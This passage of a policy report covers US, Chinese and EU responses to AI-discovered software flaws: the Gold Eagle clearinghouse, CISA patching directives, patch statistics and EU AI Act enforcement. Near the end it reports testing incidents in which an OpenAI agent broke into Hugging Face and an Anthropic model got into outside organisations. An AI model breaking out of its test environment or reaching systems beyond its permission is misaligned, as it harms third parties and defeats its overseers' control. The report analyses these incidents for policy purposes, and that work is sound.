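Lightwell's approach most directly addresses the shortage of people to write patches, since customers' money can pay engineers. But organisations that can't pay may get a fix later or not at all, unless the company shares its patches with the original project.

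Critics see Gold Eagle as one more place to report the same flaw. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing a great job and the government had no need to step in. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, would have preferred to see more resources go to existing systems. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, hopes the schemes can work together, with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". He expects most finders to tell the maintainer first and to use Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination.

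That would be a sensible division of labour and would keep the queue short, but Gold Eagle couldn't then do much about duplicate scanning, one of the main tasks in the order. Moussouris points out that it can stop its participants from searching the same code twice but has no control over researchers elsewhere. She thinks a more realistic goal is to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

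Lorenc also thinks the worry about invented flaws is a bit outdated, because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. Most of the 45 findings curl received in November were real bugs, which partly supports him, but only five were vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse that removed the other 40 from the security queue would have saved the maintainers a good deal of urgent work.

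### The Treasury's lead and the risk of theft

The choice of the Treasury surprised many specialists. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and the department knows them well. But Moussouris argues that coordination depends on trust, and that researchers and software makers have spent decades building it with CERT/CC and CISA, while the Treasury has no such relationships. Stamos notes that Congress gave CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities. The agency has lost people and frozen many of its partnerships under the current administration, and he would restaff it instead of recreating its work elsewhere.

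This objection may matter less than it seems, because CERT/CC staff still handle reports and CISA still runs the disclosure programme. The Treasury's lead is a bigger problem if the department decides which flaws to prioritise, because it knows banks best and could easily underrate a flaw in a water plant's controls.

Moussouris doubts that anyone can produce a single ranking of flaws for every organisation to follow. She writes that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's rules for prioritising patches depend on the organisation, so a hospital, a bank and a federal agency shouldn't all patch in the same order. Gold Eagle could still help by telling them which flaws attackers are exploiting and how much damage each could do, and letting them decide the order.

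Theft is a more serious danger. A database of unpatched flaws would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services, and Moussouris asks why anyone would hack more than a thousand projects when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". She also notes that access keys for CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months, which raises doubts about the government's ability to protect such a database. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that on launch day officials were still building a system to distribute flaws without leaking them.

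Gold Eagle could limit the damage by deleting technical details once the software's maker has them, or by storing them so that no single login gives access to every case. But even a stolen list of affected programs and functions could help attackers whose AI models can find a flaw from a rough description.

### What supporters expect

The strongest argument for Gold Eagle is that only a government knows, through its intelligence agencies, which industries foreign hackers are targeting and which kinds of flaw they are looking for. If maintainers can fix only ten of a hundred flaws this month, that knowledge could help them choose which ten. Lorenc says telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government".

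Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, expects the clearinghouse to be most useful to small operators such as local governments, which can't track every flaw themselves. He told GovCIO Media & Research, in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, that sharing would "level the playing field". The clearinghouse could also distribute patches that users have written for software versions the makers no longer support. For industrial systems that can't be patched, the government could suggest other protections, such as disconnecting a machine from the internet.

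Moussouris, who makes most of the criticisms, also thinks a clearinghouse that confirms findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". She advises starting with fewer flaws than the government would like, measuring the results and paying the maintainers. She also wants governments to consider making commercial software companies liable for flaws.

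### Will companies report what they find?

A company that reports a flaw in its own systems risks being asked by a regulator why the flaw was there, and a customer who later suffers a break-in might use the report in court as evidence that the company knew. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury's leadership of Gold Eagle makes this more awkward, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury.

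The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called CISA 2015, which is not the agency of the same name. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share *cyber threat indicators* with the government or one another, and it restricts how regulators can use the information. The definition of an indicator covers security vulnerabilities, so many reports to Gold Eagle should qualify. But Wiley's lawyers advise companies to look for other protection, such as a contract with the government, if they are unsure whether the act covers everything they do with Gold Eagle. Because the act protects the sharing of information, it probably wouldn't protect a company that reported a flaw, left it unpatched for a year and then lost its customers' data.

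Congress originally passed the act for ten years. Since those ran out, its protections have had a precarious life:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 30 September 2025 | The act expired during a funding dispute |
| Late 2025 | Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal until 30 September |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding law moved the expiry date to 11 December |

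The protections didn't lapse on 30 September 2026, as many companies had feared, but they were extended by only ten weeks. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced another stopgap bill to extend them.

Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a longer renewal, seeking to add a ban on government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration wants a multi-year renewal, and a senior official told reporters at Gold Eagle's launch that the effort was "fundamentally challenged" without the act. Business groups asked Congress in November to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). If that fails, the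 prospects should improve in 2027, when Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to take over the committee.

The evidence is mixed on how much the uncertainty has hurt sharing. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said that some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the 2025 lapse, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026). Daniel, whose members share information every day, told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change", but thought the act's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Both could be right, since a company with an established programme has already paid for the legal work. Gold Eagle needs new participants, so short renewals probably hurt it more than they hurt Daniel's group.

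### Attackers in the same government

A company might also worry that the NSA will exploit a flaw the company reports, since the agency breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. The order gave the NSA a consulting role in setting up Gold Eagle but left open whether NSA staff can see individual reports.

The NSA could benefit from a report without suppressing it. If Gold Eagle received a flaw on day 0 and shared it with an NSA team that day, and most users had the patch on day 59, the team could use the flaw abroad for up to 59 days without delaying anyone's repair. A slower repair would give the team more time, so it would have a reason not to hurry. Even if the NSA never did this, a German or Indian maintainer who suspected it might decide not to share flaws that could be used against their own country.

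The US has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies, including the Treasury and the Commerce Department, have a few working days to object. If they can't agree, a board of their representatives decides. It considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and what intelligence the government would lose by disclosing it.

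The charter favours disclosure but allows exceptions, for instance when an agreement with a company or a foreign partner restricts what the government can reveal. It also excludes flaws that security researchers report for quick disclosure, which would probably cover most of what arrives through VINCE. The order directs Gold Eagle to discover flaws as well as receive them, and officials plan to use Mythos for this. The flaws it discovers are a harder case because the order doesn't mention the equities process.

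Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. It didn't report how many flaws the government kept. A process that produced a few dozen disclosures a year would also struggle if AI scanning gave agencies thousands of flaws to consider.

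Rediscovery weakens the argument for keeping flaws secret and for long disclosure deadlines. If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw is 5% a month, the chance within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. At 30% a month, it is nearly 99%. At the higher rate, an agency that keeps a flaw secret for a year is almost certainly leaving its own country open to another attacker.

Flaws that a government keeps secret can also be stolen. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA exploit for Windows, which North Korean hackers then built into WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had reportedly used the exploit for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after discovering the theft.

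### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make or supply network products there to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid people to publish details before a patch is available, unless the authorities agree. Nor may people give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

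This solves the participation problem that Gold Eagle has, at least for companies the Chinese government can punish. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found the Log4j flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The following month the ministry suspended a cooperation agreement with the company for six months, reportedly because Alibaba hadn't told the ministry about the flaw promptly. Alibaba had followed normal disclosure practice, so other Chinese companies could see that doing so was no longer enough.

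Two days is too short to write most patches, so the state usually learns of a flaw before it is patched. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national emergency response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign hacking operations. This is good evidence that Chinese hackers could learn of the flaws early, but it doesn't show that they used them.

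Microsoft went further in 2022, writing that the rule had likely caused an increase in Chinese groups' use of zero-days over the previous year. Later figures don't show a steady rise. Mandiant and Google attributed eight exploited zero-days to Chinese state-backed groups in 2021, seven in 2022, twelve in 2023 and five in 2024. These counts include only attacks that were detected and traced, and Chinese hackers were also improving for other reasons, so the counts don't show whether the rule made a difference. But they make a large effect less plausible, unless the groups became much better at hiding.

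The rule could also put Chinese users at risk, since the ministry's database is as attractive to American spies as VINCE is to Chinese ones. Foreign companies that sell in China must also report flaws in products used worldwide, and the Chinese government may exploit those flaws.

Unlike the Chinese system, Gold Eagle doesn't require anyone to report to it, and the finder can send the same report directly to the maker. The US government could widen the difference by publishing a rule that bars the NSA's hacking teams from seeing reports until a patch is available, and by letting an outside auditor check who has opened them. The NSA would lose some opportunities to spy, but foreign maintainers would have much less reason to avoid Gold Eagle.

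## Can governments make organisations patch faster, and does it help?

Even if Gold Eagle helps maintainers write patches sooner, organisations still have to install them. A government can order its own agencies to install patches by a set date. The United States has done this since at least 2019, and its orders have probably made federal agencies patch faster. Governments have much less power over the companies, hospitals and town councils that run most of the vulnerable machines. Organisations outside government are installing more patches than ever but are still falling behind.

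### Why published patches stay uninstalled

An organisation first has to know that it runs the faulty program. This is easy for a web browser but hard for a library like wolfSSL, which manufacturers build into products whose buyers may never see its name. Even a buyer who knows about the library usually can't replace it themselves. *BOD 22-01*, CISA's 2021 patching order, advises asking the product's manufacturer for a patch in such cases. The buyer then has to wait for the manufacturer to add the fix to its product after the library's developer has finished it.

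Testing and approval come next. In many large organisations, a committee called a change advisory board approves changes to important systems. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, expects these boards to make very short deadlines hard to meet. Installing a patch often means restarting a server, so technicians may wait for a night or weekend when few people need it. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) argues that slow, difficult or faulty patches give patching itself a bad reputation. An administrator whose payroll system broke after the last update has good reason to wait until others have tried the next one.

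Some machines can't be patched because their maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting them. Others can be patched only rarely, since a factory may be able to stop the controller of a chemical process only during its yearly maintenance. CISA says that equipment an agency can't update is most likely old, unsupported and needed almost all the time. Such equipment therefore tends to be hard to switch off as well.

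### The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue

BOD 22-01 was a *binding operational directive*, an order that federal civilian agencies must obey by law. CISA issued it in November 2021 to make agencies concentrate on the flaws that attackers actually use, which it put at fewer than 4% of all known flaws. The directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA adds a flaw when it meets three conditions:

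- it has a CVE number;
- there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it;
- there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker.

The evidence comes from security companies, other governments, CISA's own investigations of break-ins and daily searches of public reports. CISA says it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of getting evidence. It removes an entry only if the maker's patch causes a problem worse than the flaw, and restores it once the maker has fixed the patch.

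Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods in an emergency. But the deadline started only after the first attack, so it could help only agencies that attackers hadn't reached yet. According to CISA, attackers were using half of all exploited flaws within two days of publication.

The directive covered systems that contractors ran for civilian agencies, but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence ones. Agencies' scanning tools automatically sent their results to a central dashboard, which CISA used to check compliance. From October 2022, any agency without that connection had to report every two weeks. CISA gave no waivers, so an agency that couldn't patch a machine in time had to take it off the network. But agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's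 *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

### Three days for the worst flaws

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives on defending civilian agencies. Eight days later, CISA replaced BOD 22-01 and a 2019 directive that had set deadlines for fixing serious flaws on internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of a fix on whether people outside an agency can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gains total or only partial control of the machine.

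CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for each CVE number, and agencies answer the first themselves. The answers can combine in 16 ways. The examples below come from Cybersecurity Dive and from *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by Tenable, which sells scanning software.

| In the catalogue? | Reachable from outside? | Attack automatable? | Attacker's control | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
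| Yes | Either | Either | Total | 3 days, plus a check for break-ins |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next scheduled upgrade |

An unlisted flaw can now have a three-day deadline. If an attacker could use the flaw to take over exposed machines automatically, agencies have to act even without evidence of a real attack. Unlike an order that takes effect only after the first attack, this gives them some chance of closing the flaw before attackers use it, which matters a good deal for AI-enabled attacks.

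The check for break-ins, or *forensic triage*, is also new. A patch stops further attackers from using the flaw but doesn't remove one who is already inside. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, CISA recommends that agencies collect evidence from a machine's memory before patching it, because switching the machine off destroys that evidence. Agencies should finish a report on any intrusion within 72 hours of the flaw being listed.

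In *After Cheap Discovery*, the independent researcher Sistany (2026) notes that an agency's time to patch starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency records it on one of its own machines, whichever comes first. Normally, a duty that begins when an organisation learns of a flaw gives it a reason not to look. Here the scan results go to CISA automatically, so CISA would notice if an agency scanned less. Sistany knows of no similar arrangement between governments and software makers. The European Union's new reporting duties for manufacturers, for instance, apply once attackers are exploiting a flaw.

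Sistany agrees with CISA that agencies have to set priorities, but warns about the lowest-priority flaws. These have no fixed deadline, since an agency may wait for its next scheduled upgrade to patch them. The criteria for ranking flaws are public, so an attacker can infer that those deep in internal systems will stay open longest. This would mainly help someone who had already got into the network, for instance with a stolen password.

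### Can agencies keep to the deadlines?

The deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect. CISA has already set shorter deadlines in urgent cases. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, describes an order to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear at the time.

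Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, is confident that agencies can meet the three-day deadline. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The new rules may save less work than they appear to, because the earlier directives set no deadlines for unlisted flaws on internal systems. The 1% could also grow if AI makes it possible to automate more attacks.

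Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up. Cybersecurity Dive notes that even some large departments have small security teams and don't know exactly what equipment they have. Carpenter adds that these are calendar days, so an agency that learns of a flaw on a Friday evening has until Monday evening. He also found in June that few if any commercial scanning tools could sort flaws by the directive's criteria.

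The deadlines don't bind private companies, but some companies will have to meet similar ones to keep government business. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make its new patching rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until 2028. After BOD 26-04, it brought the start date forward to 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) says it will revoke the certification of any service that isn't following the rules after 7 March 2027. This is a stronger threat than any CISA has made to agencies, because a cloud company without certification could lose its federal customers. CISA has also told agencies to review their contracts, so other suppliers may face new terms.

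For everyone else, the government mostly offers help. The June order directed CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations often lack staff, so a deadline alone would do little for them.

### Fix times got worse in 2025

The best recent evidence comes from the telecommunications company Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. The security company Qualys supplied over a billion records for the report and published further results in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). In the table, an *instance* is one listed flaw on one machine.

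| Flaws in the KEV catalogue | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Left entirely untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Instances still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |
| Instances fixed before listing | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Total instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

The last row largely explains the others. If 27% of instances were still open after 28 days in 2024 and 35% in 2025, organisations had closed about 216 million by then in 2024 and 343 million in 2025. They fixed 59% more, but the number to fix grew by 78%. Verizon, quoted by CyberScoop, said there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time".

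Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug-finding, so that surge does not explain the extra work. Organisations were falling behind before Mythos Preview existed, and they now also have to deal with the flaws it found.

Abbasi concludes that organisations need automatic repair because hiring more people or buying more of the same tools can't close the gap. Qualys sells products for managing this kind of risk, so it benefits if customers believe this, but its data give the argument some support. Among the instances that organisations closed, the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days. Teams were as quick as before with the flaws they reached, but they reached a smaller share. However, fix times improved from 2022 to 2024 without a switch to full automation, which suggests that ordinary effort can work when the workload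 grows more slowly.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Moody's 87-day median. Organisations in a scanning company's data have at least bought a scanner, so they are probably more careful than average.

### Is it the order or the publicity?

Earlier studies compared listed flaws with unlisted ones, and federal agencies with other organisations. In October 2023 Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, told Congress that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in two years. The Record reports that by then CISA could see the flaws in 102 agencies' systems. Goldstein also said agencies fixed listed flaws on internet-facing systems 36 days sooner than unlisted ones, according to SC Media. CISA was describing its own programme, and the figures don't show how fast agencies would have fixed the flaws without the order.

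The security company Bitsight (2024) scanned a much wider group of more than a million organisations from the outside, including companies, schools and local governments, as The Record describes. Half of the listed flaws it detected were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted flaws.

The catalogue doesn't account for all of that difference. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* (2024) gives Bitsight's results by severity. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times faster, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. All three ratios are below the overall 3.5, so part of the overall gap must come from the mix of flaws. Listed flaws are more often severe, and organisations fix severe flaws sooner anyway. CISA also lists only flaws that have a remedy, while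 some unlisted ones may have no patch to install.

Most of the organisations in Bitsight's sample had no legal duty to follow the catalogue. If they fixed listed flaws faster, it was because the listing caught their attention or they had heard about the attacks from the same sources as CISA. Organisations fixed flaws that ransomware gangs used about 2.5 times faster than other listed flaws, which also suggests that they respond to threats they recognise. Publicity therefore probably explains much of the effect outside government.

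The order seems to help the agencies it binds patch faster. Bitsight found them 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a listed flaw by CISA's deadline. Organisations in general met the deadline for only 40% of listed flaws, which suggests that agencies met it for about 65%. Some of the difference may come from the dashboard, which shows agencies what they have to fix, or from better funding. Bitsight didn't compare how much agencies and similar companies sped up after November 2021, which would help separate these causes. Still, a legal duty combined with constant reporting very likely made some difference.

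Neither the order nor the publicity prevented the decline in 2025. Verizon's figures mostly describe organisations outside the federal government, so they don't show whether patching by federal agencies declined too. CISA could show this by publishing yearly completion rates from its dashboard, and it should publish them for the new deadlines.

### Britain's hackathons

The British government tried giving its technical staff AI models and time to use them. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre organised weekly events where teams scanned the public code of nine departments. The teams found 407 problems, including ways to bypass a login and to run an attacker's code on a government machine, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*.

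The centre says departments had dealt with all the critical and high-risk flaws they judged exploitable, but it doesn't say how many of the 407 that was. Muncaster goes further, writing that the government found and patched hundreds of flaws. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place, while some were zero-days. The centre found no evidence that attackers had used any of them.

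The project cost £13,000 in model use, or about £32 per finding. That excludes staff time, which probably cost more because the models produced possible flaws faster than people could check them. The centre found that many models were similarly good at scanning code when experts had broken the work into small, well-defined tasks. If so, a government doesn't need early access to the best model to scan code this way.

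The hackathons are encouraging, but they were a relatively easy case because the departments could change their own code. They didn't have to wait for a vendor's patch or persuade thousands of customers to install it. The centre expects the next big job to be linking ranking, review and patch-writing without overwhelming the people involved.

### Patches written by AI

AI might also help with any extra work it creates. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems competed to find and repair flaws in open-source programs. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 of them.

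Results have since improved. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in tests on programs written in C and C++, two languages prone to memory errors. A patch counts as plausible if it stops the original exploit and passes the program's existing tests, but it can do both and still be wrong. Suppose a program crashes when it receives any message longer than 256 characters, and the known exploit sends 300. A patch that rejects messages of exactly 300 characters would stop the exploit and probably pass every existing test, but an attacker could still crash the program by sending 301.

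Real projects have had similar trouble. Some AI-written patches for Cloudflare and curl would have introduced new faults. Sistany reports that makers of commercial repair tools advertise that developers accept 60–70% of the tools' patches. At that rate, someone has to read all of every 100 patches to find the 30 to 40 to reject. This can still be quicker than writing the patches by hand, but the reviewer has to understand the code.

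Sistany also argues that making patches easier to write won't speed up repair much, because most of the effort goes into other steps. The maker has to check what else a change affects, adapt it for each older version still in use and schedule a release, and then customers have to upgrade. Sistany concedes that nobody has published a breakdown of this effort that would settle the matter. The argument fits large companies better than small open-source projects, where a single volunteer may both write and review a patch, and a good draft could save much of the work.

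The flaws that AI can't repair may also be the worst ones. A missing check in one function is fairly easy to fix. But if two parts of a system trust each other when they shouldn't, the repair may mean redesigning both, and an attacker could gain a great deal from the flaw. As AI clears the easy cases, these harder flaws will make up a larger share of the backlog. The backlog would still be much shorter, which seems better overall.

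### When patching breaks things

AI could also install patches without waiting for human approval, as Abbasi recommends. Many browsers and phones already update themselves. This works well because their makers can test an update on typical devices and withdraw it if it fails. But a hospital's records system may depend on an unusual combination of programs that no maker has tested.

Automatic updates can also spread mistakes quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The update contained information for detecting attacks rather than a patch, but a faulty patch could spread the same way. Installing each update on a small group of machines first limits the damage but briefly delays the update for the rest.

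Outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration's network raised the same concern. According to the Associated Press, the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Nobody in authority blamed patching for the others. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, and the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The NSA's outage is weak evidence against CISA's deadlines, because CISA's directives don't apply to national security systems.

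Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on the machine and the flaw. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000, so installing it untested has an expected cost of $1,000. If a break-in would cost $2 million and testing catches every fault, testing first is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during the delay is below 0.05%. The risk could easily be higher for an internet-facing server with a flaw that attackers are already using, and much lower for an internal machine with an obscure flaw. This is a good argument for CISA's tiers over a single deadline.

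The three-day deadline can cause outages even when the patch is good. Software makers sometimes need more than three days to write a patch, so an agency may have to disconnect an important system until the patch is ready.

### Protection without a patch

Disconnecting a machine is the most drastic of several measures that work without a patch. An agency can remove the faulty program or switch off the feature that contains the flaw. It can also divide its network into sections, so that an attacker who breaks into one machine can't reach the rest. Another option is to put a *proxy*, which filters incoming traffic, in front of the machine. A water company that can't stop its pump controllers could cut their connection to the internet and let engineers reach them only through one closely watched computer.

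Under CISA's new directive, an agency that takes a system off the internet can get a longer deadline for fixing its flaws. FedRAMP likewise lets cloud companies make a flaw less dangerous instead of removing it completely, as long as attackers can no longer reach it from the internet or automate the attack. This gives technicians time to test a patch properly.

Unlike patching deadlines, these measures can work before a patch exists. Many attacks now come before the patch, so even an agency that installed every patch within an hour would be vulnerable to them. A machine that outsiders can't reach is much harder to attack, even through a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

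Temporary protections are weaker against an attacker who gets in another way. If an employee gives away a password, an intruder may reach the part of the network where the unpatched machines are. A filter that recognises one exploit may miss a variant, and an attacker can use an AI model to try many variants cheaply. Sistany would count a flaw as fixed only when it is removed from the software, and would report temporary protections separately. Otherwise an organisation could meet its deadline with a filter, forget the patch, and expose the flaw again when someone changes the filter's settings a year later.

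## What do the European Union's binding rules add?

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable models, and its Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers report flaws that attackers are using. American developers, by contrast, can decline to have their models tested before release, and American software makers can ignore Gold Eagle. The EU began enforcing its duties in August and September 2026, so we can see how the authorities are using their powers, but it's too early to measure whether the duties have prevented any attacks.

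### What developers have to do

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes "cyber offence" among these harms. As adopted, the act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

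A developer must notify the Commission when it is developing such a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this applies to open-source models too, which the American review reportedly leaves out. Article 55 of the act, reprinted in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, then requires the developer to:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it do harm, and document the results;
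- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the machines that hold it, against theft and tampering.

These duties are broad, so the Commission endorsed a voluntary code of practice in 2025 that spells them out. Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In most cases, outside evaluators must also test the model. A developer has two days to report that its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of the model's files.

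Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. Meta still has the same legal duties but has to show that it meets them some other way.

A developer doesn't need approval to release a model once it has done the tests and written the report. This is a weaker check than the approval in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, but stronger than the June order, because a developer can't lawfully skip the tests. But the code lets each company decide how much risk it will accept, so a company could stay within its own limits and still release a dangerous model.

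### The Commission's powers since August

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

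The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for a model's files, its source code and the servers it runs on during an evaluation, with at least the access that the developer's own employees have. If necessary, the Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This should make it harder for the developer to learn which tasks the evaluators use and train its next model on them. But the developer might then not notice if an evaluator's account were stolen.

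The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the act. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not need such a finding to stop Fable 5. The EU's requirement for a finding may not protect developers much, though, because failing to reduce a systemic risk is itself a breach.

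A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can ask to see the file, whereas Anthropic says it had 90 minutes in June. The European procedure is fairer and more predictable, but it could be too slow if attackers were already using a jailbreak, which makes the emergency power important.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has used its new powers to ask about the summer's testing incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Legal force made a difference here because a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading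 answer to a formal request.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the requests in Dublin on 14 October without naming the companies. Five days earlier she had told the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

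Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both companies' models broke out during tests, so the companies have an obvious defence.

There are three arguments on the other side:

- Article 55 explicitly includes risks that arise from a model's development. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.
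- The exclusion ends when a model goes on the market. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in the EU, the exclusion wouldn't obviously apply.
- A company's own use of a model can count as putting it on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this can happen when a developer builds the model into a system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk.

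The third argument applies better to an agent that writes a company's code every day than to one taking part in a test, because a test isn't obviously a "service". The second could help the Commission more against Anthropic than against OpenAI, whose break-in involved an unreleased model. OpenAI therefore seems to have the better defence, though a court might give more weight to the duty to assess development risks.

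If the exclusion covers every hacking test before release, the EU's rules would mostly apply only after some of the riskiest work is over.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU.

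OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and almost five months later there has been no formal investigation. By contrast, the US government took Fable 5 offline about a day after Amazon's warning.

### Access to Mythos

The Next Web reports that the EU had sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The agency reportedly joined Project Glasswing.

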